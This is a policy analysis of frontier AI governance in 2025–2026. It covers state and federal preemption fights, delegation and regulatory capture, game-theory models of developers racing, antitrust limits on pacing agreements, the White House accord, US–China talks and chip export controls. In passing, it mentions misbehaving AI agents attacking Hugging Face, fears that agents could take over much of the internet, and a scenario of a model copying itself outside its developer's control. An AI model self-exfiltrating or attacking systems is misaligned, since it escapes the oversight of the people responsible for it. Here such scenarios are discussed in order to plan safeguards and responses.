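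President Trump meanwhile signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to legislate. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reports that the White House's framework would stop states regulating AI development but leave them other powers, such as enforcing general laws against fraud.

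In July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal law would impliedly preempt state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the objection of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, that neither the president nor the FTC has authority to override state law. The objection is strong where the agency relies only on its own statement. An agency can preempt state law when Congress has given it that power, but it cannot give itself the power by issuing a policy statement.

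Executive pressure may still influence states. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's law, and the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court ruled. Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons, but a state has to consider the cost of defending a law when deciding whether to keep it. In the terms of Maas's review, the federal executive had a pathway to influence the law but lacked the lever to repeal it.

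By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law preempting the state frontier AI statutes. A June draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Their FRONTIER Act of July was narrower and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office described this clause as aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws. If the clause became law with the word "new" in it, the states could argue that the duties they already impose on developers survived.

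In November Trahan proposed changing the clause into a floor, so that more protective state laws would stand. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that she might go ahead without him. Any bill Congress has not passed by early January will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers. That makes a floor more likely than a ceiling, although the president could veto either.

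### Britain and China

Britain has no statute on frontier models. Ministers expect existing regulators, such as those for data protection and competition, to deal with AI in their own fields. The AI Security Institute, part of the government's technology department, tests frontier models by agreement with developers. Ministers created it in 2023 without an Act of Parliament and could change its tasks in the same way, but they would probably need new powers from Parliament to compel a developer to hand over a model or delay a release. British courts cannot strike down an Act, so a government with a secure majority faces fewer formal obstacles than the European Commission or an American president. Its main constraints are political will and parliamentary time.

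Chinese agencies can write binding rules without going to the legislature. The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023. It issued the final version with six other bodies, and the measures took effect on 15 August. They require a security assessment for public services that could influence public opinion, and the agencies could amend them the same way. Changing a national statute requires the National People's Congress or its Standing Committee, which added a provision on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no computing threshold. Such a definition cannot go out of date as a threshold can, but a regulator that adopted it would need someone to judge which models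 qualified.

### Who lobbied for what

Frontier developers have disagreed about state bills. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024, while Anthropic concluded that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs. In August 2025, OpenAI sought uniform rules by asking Governor Newsom to treat developers as meeting state requirements if they followed the EU's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal center. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 the following month.

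Policy analysts say in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that large technology companies have increasingly pressed Congress for preemption. Trade groups do some of this lobbying for their members. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes one of them, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which opposed Connecticut's SB 5, a broad AI law, and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. CCIA's chief economist estimated that preemption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from businesses adopting AI faster under preemption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.

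At a debate in December 2026, CCIA head Matt Schruers warned that states might define AI products differently and that small businesses would bear the heaviest costs (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The concern about definitions also applies to frontier developers. The concern about small businesses is weaker for the frontier laws, because these place their main duties on very large companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, for example, a developer counts as "large" only if it has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

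Fiefia replied that states can try different approaches and give Congress examples to build on. He said of a three-year freeze on state laws that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against the freeze in June. But state laws are useful as tests only if someone compares the results, and if every state copies SB 53, Congress will learn little from the later laws.

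### How much should a legislature delegate?

Speed is part of the argument for delegation. A delegated change to the EU threshold needs three to six months of scrutiny, on top of the time to prepare it. The Omnibus took just over eight months, so delegation might save little time when lawmakers are united and face a deadline. Delegation would save much more time if an amendment took as long as the original AI Act. American supporters of preemption have been trying to pass a law for at least 17 months, which suggests that an agency with no delegated powers could wait a long time for Congress to act.

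Expertise is another reason to delegate, because an agency that reads incident reports and tests models can learn that a threshold is wrong before most legislators do. But delegation does not create this expertise, and an agency without staff or information may adopt whatever threshold the industry proposes. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined 24 countries and found that most were better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

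Regulatory capture occurs when an agency comes to serve the industry it supervises. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want, since each company has much at stake and each voter has little. Frontier AI seems especially exposed to this risk because there are few developers, they hold most of the information, and they can offer regulators well-paid jobs. Keeping a decision in the legislature makes it more visible, because members have to vote in public. But it does not remove the risk, since legislators depend on the same companies for information and sometimes for campaign money.

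The details of a delegated power affect who benefits from lobbying. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce could only *raise* the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending. Raising them would release some developers from their duties, while a model that became dangerous with less computation would stay outside the law until Congress acted. Developers would have a reason to lobby the under secretary for higher thresholds, but people worried about smaller models would gain nothing by lobbying for lower ones. A power to move the thresholds both ways, subject to a veto by Congress, would better suit a field where algorithms keep improving. Supporters of the one-way power could reply that it prevents an unelected official from imposing duties on small companies. A minimum threshold set in the statute would meet that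 concern with less risk.

The president may also capture an agency. The commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary and could order a developer to stop its work. A president could press the secretary to use such orders against a disfavoured company, or never to use them. The bill protects better against unfair orders than against inaction. The secretary would have to justify an order at an expedited hearing, and the developer could then go to court. If the secretary issued no orders, Congress would have reports on how often the power had been used but no order to review. State attorneys general could still fine developers that broke the transparency and audit rules, which gives some protection if federal officials lose interest.

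Some of the decisions the bill delegates are value judgments. Very large developers would have to hire licensed independent verification organisations, private bodies that would assess whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, defined as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh the risk. Engineers can estimate the chance of an accident, but they have no special authority to decide how much danger the public should accept for cheaper software or faster research. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, would report every year on the verifiers' independence, but developers would still hire and pay the verifiers.

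Delegation to regulators is easiest to justify for measurable details that go out of date quickly, such as computing thresholds and reporting formats. It is harder to justify for decisions about how much risk is acceptable, and legislators should at least define acceptable risk more closely. Emergency stops fall between the two, because a legislature cannot meet fast enough to stop a dangerous release but can require that each stop order expire and be open to court review.

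| Instrument | Who can change it | Procedure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU computing threshold | The Commission; Parliament or the Council can block the change | Delegated act after consulting national experts | Normally three to six months of scrutiny, plus preparation |
| The Commission's delegated power over the threshold | Parliament or the Council | Revocation | Can take effect the day after publication |
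| Duties and deadlines in the AI Act | Parliament and the Council together | Legislation on a proposal from the Commission | Just over eight months for the Omnibus |
| FTC policy statement on state AI laws | The FTC | Public comment and a vote | Proposed in July 2026; still a proposal in late November |
| Definitions in SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The state's legislature and governor | New statute, unless the law delegates the power | About nine months from introduction to signature for each original law |
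| Federal preemption of state frontier laws | Congress and the president | Federal statute | Not achieved 17 months after the Senate's 99–1 vote |
| A British duty on frontier developers | Parliament | Act of Parliament | No such Act yet |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | The Cyberspace Administration and other agencies | Agency rule after public comment | About four months from draft to force |

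## What can developers and states change only together?

A frontier developer can delay its own next model, and a legislature can delay the models of every developer in its jurisdiction, but usually neither can slow a rival outside its control. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped most of its pledge to pause, and governments use it about each other. Whether a developer or government should therefore go fast still depends on what it would gain or lose by doing so.

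### A game with two developers

The numbers in this game are invented. Developers A and B each choose whether to be careful or go fast, without knowing the other's choice. A careful developer holds a model back until it passes its safety tests. The first number in each cell of the table is the value of the result to A, and the second is its value to B, counting both profit and safety.

| | B is careful | B goes fast |
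|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A goes fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. A therefore goes fast in either case, and so does B. Each gets 2, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises alone do not solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise to be careful still gains by going fast.

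A regulator can solve this problem by fining any developer it catches going fast. Let *e* be the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection times the fine. Going fast is now worth 4 − *e* against a careful rival and 2 − *e* against a fast one, so being careful is better in both cases if *e* is above 1. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the fine has to be above 5. If better monitoring raised that chance to 50 per cent, a fine above 2 would be enough. Both developers would then be careful, get 3 each and pay no fines, so each has a reason to support the rule even though it could be fined for going fast.

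If the penalty is removed and the value of going fast alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust rushed models, a developer with a careful rival does better by being careful (3 against 2.5). A developer with a fast rival still does better by going fast (2 against 1). The outcomes where both are careful and where both go fast are therefore stable, because neither developer gains by changing its choice alone.

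What a developer does now depends on what it expects. Let *p* be the probability that its rival will be careful. The expected values are:

- being careful: 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*
- going fast: 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 0.5*p*

Being careful is better only if *p*, the chance that the rival will be careful, is above two thirds. A developer that puts *p* at 60 per cent will go fast, even though it would prefer both to be careful, and its rival may be making the same calculation. Even a weak rule is useful in this second game, because an expected penalty of 0.5 for going fast lowers the necessary probability from two thirds to one third. The same penalty would change nothing in the prisoner's dilemma.

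### Which numbers can a rule alter?

A legislature can set the fine and raise the chance of detection by requiring audits or protecting employees who report a breach. It can also help a developer that is careful when others are not, for example by having public bodies buy from it. Developers could do some of this among themselves by contract.

A developer's reward for rushing when others don't depends mostly on outside conditions: how many customers switch to the most capable model, how much investors will pay for a lead, and how long a lead lasts. Legislators can influence this reward through liability for accidents, but they cannot set it directly. A developer can try to lower it by persuading customers to value safety.

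A third developer outside the rule makes cooperation harder. Suppose this developer, C, always goes fast, and takes business worth 1.5 from each careful developer but none from a fast one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the expected penalty needed to keep A and B careful rises from 1 to 2.5, so with a 20 per cent chance of detection the fine must exceed 12.5. Even if the rule works, A and B get only 1.5 each, less than the 2 each they would get if both went fast without it, so both have a reason to lobby for repeal.

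In the second game, A would get 1.5 by being careful alongside B and 2.5 by going fast alone, so the careful outcome is no longer stable, however much A and B trust each other. But if C, the outside rival, is so far behind that it takes only 0.25 from each careful developer, the careful outcome remains stable, although A and B must now each be at least five-sixths sure that the other will be careful. An argument about an outside rival therefore needs an estimate of how close that rival is.

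Real developers also compete with the same rivals repeatedly. A developer might be careful now because it expects a rival to retaliate later if it is careless. That threat works only if each can see what the other is doing, but training runs are mostly secret until a company releases the result.

### The call to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly, without halting training (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). He links to the website of an open letter with a similar title, "Pacing the Frontier".

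Amodei argued for acting now because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and because the July attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of misbehaving agents could do. He worried that in six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from one well-informed person with a commercial interest, and the July attack itself caused little economic damage. Amodei thought slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He thought researchers could learn more from current models, so an extra year or two would be useful.

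His plan has three steps, which differ in who has to agree:

| Step | Who must act | Effect in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators inside each company | Each developer alone | Raises the chance of detection |
| Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress | Developers in democratic countries, with government support | Could add a penalty |
| Coordination with authoritarian governments | Several states | Could bring in rivals outside the rule |

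Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reports that rival executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. These endorsements are weak evidence of what their companies would do. In both games, each developer would rather everyone be careful than everyone go fast, so an executive can sincerely support joint restraint and still plan to go fast if his rivals slow down.

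The two governments that would have to take the third step were hostile. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a newsletter article by Alberto, reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development.

Critics in the United States objected that Anthropic would gain from the plan. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* predicted that costly rules would protect large companies from new ones. It also doubted that the evaluators would be independent, noting that METR has received money from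 Open Philanthropy, a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

Amodei's motives are a reason to look closely at the design of a slowdown, though they do not settle whether it would reduce danger. Two rules could cause a similar delay at the frontier but help different companies. A limit on how quickly each company may improve would preserve the leader's advantage, while a rule that stopped every company at the same level of capability until it met a safety standard would let followers catch up.

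### Does competition law let rivals agree to slow down?

A company in the United States may slow its AI development on its own for almost any reason, but agreeing with its rivals to do so is much riskier. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without examining their benefits in detail. *AI Pacing Agreements*, guidance for developers from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that such an agreement could be characterised as restricting output or slowing innovation.

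A pacing agreement between frontier developers may break competition law even if it is meant to improve safety. In the 1970s the American society of professional engineers banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, because the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition is harmful. European competition law also covers agreements to limit innovation. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their cars cleaned diesel exhaust. Frontier developers could reasonably argue that the carmakers withheld a safety improvement, whereas a pacing agreement would delay a danger, but the engineers made a similar safety argument and lost.

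The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, an American law on joint research, gives limited help. It requires courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms, and it can reduce the damages participants pay. The law firm Holland & Knight considers the protection partial and advises companies to involve government. A shared project to test models would fit the Act more easily than a promise to train fewer of them.

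Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging", and Miller describes him as asking for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits. Only Congress could grant a complete waiver. The Justice Department can say it does not intend to sue, but private parties and state attorneys general could still sue. The problem is different in the EU because, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, Europe "has nobody to ask". Since 2004, companies there have had to judge for themselves whether an agreement qualifies for an exemption. The Commission can give informal guidance on new questions but does not normally approve agreements in advance.

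In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and argue that developers can hold safety talks without one. Their position is compatible with much of Holland & Knight's, because the risk depends on what the developers discuss. The table gives rough judgments for the United States, and the details of a case could change them.

| What developers might do | Legal risk |
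|---|---|
| Slow down after deciding independently | Low |
| Share testing methods and reports of incidents | Fairly low, if they keep commercial plans out of it |
| Lobby together for a law that slows all of them | Low, because the law protects joint petitions to government |
| Agree on release dates or a limit on training | High, unless Congress permits it |
| Obey a statute that limits all of them | Low |

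Developers in the second game need confidence in each other more than they need a penalty. The simplest way to build that confidence is to exchange assurances about future releases, but a court could treat those private assurances as an illegal agreement. A statute avoids this problem. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing, because it also covers those unwilling to cooperate.

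### The White House accord

What the companies signed on 29 September, 17 days after the essay, was an accord with President Trump. Its title is "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

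1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including controls to stop them breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

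The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang of the chip designer Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The signatories accept that putting its terms into law later may make sense.

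The accord is a norm in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar because it has no "or else", meaning no sanction for noncompliance. It also does not limit the pace of development. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves".

The outside auditors might make a breach more likely to be detected, but with no fine, the only penalty a company can expect is any harm to its reputation. The accord could still help developers in the second game if each learned that its rivals were being careful. But the auditors report to a committee of the company they audit, so rivals may learn little. The companies also choose their own auditors, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no single testing method. Two companies could therefore pass their audits after meeting very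 different standards.

The signatories have since agreed some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a meeting on 3 December at which the companies undertook that by the end of the month they would form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce how they will introduce the internal controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor by a given date much more easily than whether the auditor can see enough to do the job.

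### The dialogue between the United States and China

A government that slows its own developers risks letting them fall behind foreign rivals, just as a company that slows down alone risks falling behind domestic ones. The United States and China matter more than any other pair of states because they are home to most frontier developers.

In late September Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' announcements. Both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a direct channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, and the Chinese government said it would take place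 in November.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports his warning that the two countries' interests would not always align. Six days later the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips.

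Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent gives two descriptions of an agreement on military AI that differ in scope. He says in one that humans should take part in "any military decisions", and in the other that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human involved. The second version would leave room for autonomous systems in smaller operations. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) is more general than either. It reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always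 remain under human control.

Both governments have a strong interest in avoiding a war that neither chose to start. On this subject they may be in something like the second game, where each will keep humans in command if it believes the other will. The incident channel could help by letting one side explain an accident before the other mistakes it for an attack. Verification is much harder, because neither side can see whether the other's officers considered a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation.

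None of these commitments limits how fast either country's developers may train new models. AsiaOne's report on the summit mentions no separate session of the dialogue. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where the dialogue will compete for attention with tariffs and chips. Bessent argues that rivalry will not affect the military agreement. Even if he is right, he may be describing very narrow cooperation, since he also says American developers must keep their lead.

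### Plans for when prevention fails

Rivals that cannot agree on how fast to develop AI may still be able to tell each other what they would do in an emergency. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety frameworks focus on preventing disasters and neglect how organisations would have to work together once one began. A framework may state which test result would stop a release, but it rarely describes what a cloud provider, a hospital or a government should expect from the developer in a crisis, so their first serious conversation with the developer might take place during the emergency.

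Mengesha attributes the gap to the economics of public goods. Everyone benefits if society is ready for an accident, but the developer that slows its work or pays for spare capacity bears the cost. Companies also like to keep their plans vague so they are free to bargain with regulators and respond to competitors.

Mengesha connects this to experiments on climate cooperation, in which participants had to contribute enough money together to avert a disaster. When they did not know how much was enough, contributions collapsed, even among people who preferred to cooperate and understood the stakes. His explanation is that each participant became less sure what the others would do. The same mechanism operates in the second game, where a developer goes fast once its confidence in its rival drops below two thirds. Because the experiments tested people rather than companies with shareholders, they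 are better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of its strength in AI.

His remedy is a Scenario Response Registry, run by a public authority. It would work in four stages:

1. An independent panel with changing membership writes a set of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself outside its developer's control but fails to improve itself.
2. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies each file a plan. The plan states what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they have set aside for it.
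3. The authority compares the plans and looks for gaps, duplication and conflicts.
4. Exercises and real incidents show which scenarios and plans need changing.

In the scenario of the escaped model, for instance, a developer might plan to ask cloud providers to shut down any server running a copy, while a provider might plan to wait for a court order. Each plan could seem sensible to the organisation that wrote it, and the organisations would have to compare plans to discover that nobody intended to act in the first few hours.

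Mengesha suggests rewards for good plans, such as access to public computing or eligibility for government contracts. A participant could also post a bond, a sum it would lose if it didn't act as promised. The bond would work like the fine in the prisoner's dilemma. If the authority has a 20 per cent chance of detecting a failure, a bond of 6 creates an expected penalty of 1.2, just enough to make care the better choice. Without a bond or some other penalty, the registry would help mainly in the second game, by giving each developer better information about the others.

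Mengesha thinks a first version would need only some scenarios, some willing participants, regular exercises and a body to review the plans. He does not expect a global registry soon, because rival states conceal their capabilities and distrust each other. National registries and agreements between friendly governments could start earlier, if their procedures were compatible enough to join up later. He takes this polycentric approach partly from Ostrom.

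Mengesha acknowledges that the proposal has limits. The scenarios may be too narrow to include the accident that happens, or so broad that nobody can prepare for them. Organisations may file impressive plans that they have no ability or intention to carry out, and officials may mistake these plans for readiness. Developers may try to keep awkward scenarios off the list, while agencies may add scenarios that expand their powers. He recommends restricting access to sensitive plans and reviewing the arrangement regularly.

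Competition law could also be an obstacle, because a plan that states when a company would stop training gives its rivals commercially useful information. Filing the plan with a public authority is safer than sending it to competitors, but the authority would still have to decide how much of it to share. If it shared almost nothing, the registry would do little to raise rivals' confidence in each other.

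### Is the race a given?

Competition to build more capable AI would ease if all the developers slowed down, so together they have the power to change it. A single developer can do little except compete over the next few months. Executives and officials often extend this to everyone, saying that a race is already under way and that nobody can do anything except run in it.

Some critics go further and argue that calling the race inevitable helps to cause it. Whether they are right depends on which game the developers are playing. In the prisoner's dilemma, talk of a race has little direct effect, because going fast is the better choice whatever the rival does. In the second game, such talk can be self-fulfilling. If executives keep hearing that their rivals will never slow down, their estimate of *p* falls below two thirds and they go fast, which leads their rivals to conclude that the warnings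 were correct.

Talk of a race may also change the payoffs over time. Investors who believe in it offer more money to the leading company, and officials who believe in it are less willing to impose penalties. Companies then sign computing agreements that make any later pause more expensive. These expectations and commitments are quasi-parameters, meaning that they are fixed for the next release but each round of competition changes them.

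Karpf writes that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable", because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. His position therefore doesn't depend on the power of words. Regulation can change incentives even in the prisoner's dilemma, where a large enough penalty would lead both developers to be careful. But the rule may not cover every rival, so someone who thinks that Chinese developers are close behind can accept everything Karpf writes about American law and still reject a purely American slowdown.

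It is hard to tell which game the developers are in. Holland & Knight report that OpenAI paused some of its training after the July attack, while its rivals were free to continue. This counts against the strongest version of the claim, that no leading company can ever slow down alone. But the attack had just made going fast more dangerous for OpenAI, so the pause is weaker evidence of how the company would behave in ordinary times.

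Anthropic has promised to match its closest rivals' reduction in risk if they can all make a strong safety argument. This promise is a different kind of evidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer would gain most by going fast when its rivals meet that condition. The promise therefore makes sense if Anthropic is in the second game, or if it gives real weight to keeping its word. The board can still revoke the promise, and no competitor has tested it yet.

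In the second game, a developer that wrongly assumes its rival will go fast gets 2.5 instead of 3, a loss of only 0.5, but its careful rival loses 2. Companies therefore have too little reason to check whether their fears about each other are justified, and a regulator has good reason to ask for evidence before accepting a developer's claim that it had no choice.

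## Are market structure and computing supply fixed?

Developers that say they cannot slow down usually cite competition from rivals. They also depend on investors, chips and electricity, which other people control. An executive has to take most of these conditions as given over a month, but governments, suppliers and the developers themselves can change many of them over several years.

### The market in late 2026

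Few companies train frontier models. Four American companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, had models that scored above 155 on the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) compiles from many tests. The strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came mostly from China. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6.

The chip market is even narrower. Nvidia sells more than half of the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI data centres, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026). Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, and AMD sells a rival product. Most of these companies rely on one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, for their most advanced chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory these chips need. A new factory for advanced chips or memory takes years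 to build.

Chips were scarce enough in November 2026 that Nvidia said it could lose some customers without losing revenue. The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that new export rules would cut the company's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the next year. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that the long backlog of orders would prevent a fall, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), which relays TechCrunch. She had an interest in reassuring investors, but her answer makes sense only if other buyers were waiting.

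Developers have committed large sums to secure computing supply. In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced a plan to invest $500 billion in American data centres over four years. Anthropic's computing agreements are estimated at up to $517 billion.

### Why a signed contract makes a pause expensive

Suppose a month of computing costs a developer 10 and earns it 12. If the developer rents by the month, pausing for a month costs it 2, because it gives up 12 in revenue and saves 10 in rent. If it has signed a five-year contract, it still owes the 10, so the same pause costs it 12.

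The developer could sublet the idle chips. If a tenant paid 7, the developer's loss would fall from 12 to 5. Tenants are easy to find during a shortage, but the most likely tenant is another developer, and renting to one would help a rival train. If every developer paused at once, no rival would gain, but there would be few tenants and each developer would lose closer to 12. A developer that stopped only training could use some of the chips to serve existing customers, so its loss would depend on how many of those customers were waiting for capacity.

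*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes the wider pattern as a chain in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes new capabilities possible, and capabilities may or may not raise productivity. Expected productivity then justifies the next round of finance. Herrera warns that finance can grow faster than the value it was supposed to produce. A developer in that position needs revenue soon, which gives it a reason to release its next model early. The framework is conceptual, and Herrera does not test it on data or estimate how strong this pressure is.

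Before signing a computing contract, a developer can limit the cost of a later pause by asking for a clause that suspends payments if a regulator orders a halt, or one that lets it defer capacity after a serious incident. Suppliers would charge for such a clause, and would charge more during a shortage. After signing, the developer needs the supplier's consent to add one.

### How long can a rule on a few companies restrain a capability?

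Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The lag limits what a legislature can achieve by regulating only the leading companies. If a rule makes them withhold a dangerous capability for a year, but open-weight developers outside the rule reach the same capability and publish it after four months, the rule has kept it from the public for only four months. Nobody can recall the weights afterwards, since anyone may have copied them.

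Four months may be too short an estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 finding that the lag in cyber capabilities is six to seven months. A LessWrong post, *how far behind are open models*, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make the models look weaker than they are.

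The calculation also assumes that followers advance independently of the leaders. If they learn from the leaders' published methods or train on the outputs of the leaders' models, slowing the leaders will slow the followers too, and the rule will hold for longer. A rule that only delays public release would slow the followers less than one that delays training.

A computing threshold may miss the followers. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Yet the model scored within two points of GPT-5. OpenAI had released GPT-5 less than six months earlier and probably trained it with about ten times as much computation, though Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

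### How Washington changes the supply of chips

The American government can change foreign developers' access to advanced chips, which the developers themselves have to take as given. It does this through the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of those chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments, so a rule change can bind exporters on the day BIS publishes it.

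The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. The bureau had presumed that it would refuse licences to sell chips such as Nvidia's older but still powerful H200 to China. It now considers each application separately, on several conditions. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from American users. Shipments to China may not exceed half of what American customers have received, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips.

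An even quicker method is to stop enforcing a rule. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required licences for advanced chips worldwide and set limits by country. Companies had to comply from 15 May. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) explains that the under secretary in charge of BIS told his enforcement staff to ignore the rule until the agency could repeal it. It stayed on the books for another eighteen months but was not a rule in use.

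Trade talks have also changed the export controls. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (2025) describes a rule that extended restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on American blacklists. BIS suspended the rule six weeks after it took effect, following negotiations with China.

| Date | Change | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Worldwide licensing under the AI Diffusion Rule | BIS rule |
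| April 2025 | Licences needed for more of Nvidia's sales to China | New licence requirement |
| May 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule not enforced | Instruction to officials |
| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule takes effect | BIS interim rule |
| November 2025 | Affiliates Rule suspended for a year | BIS rule |
| January 2026 | H200 sales to China considered case by case | BIS rule, after the president's announcement in December |
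| November 2026 | Licences needed for remote access by Chinese companies; AI Diffusion Rule repealed | BIS interim rule |

None of these changes needed a vote in Congress.

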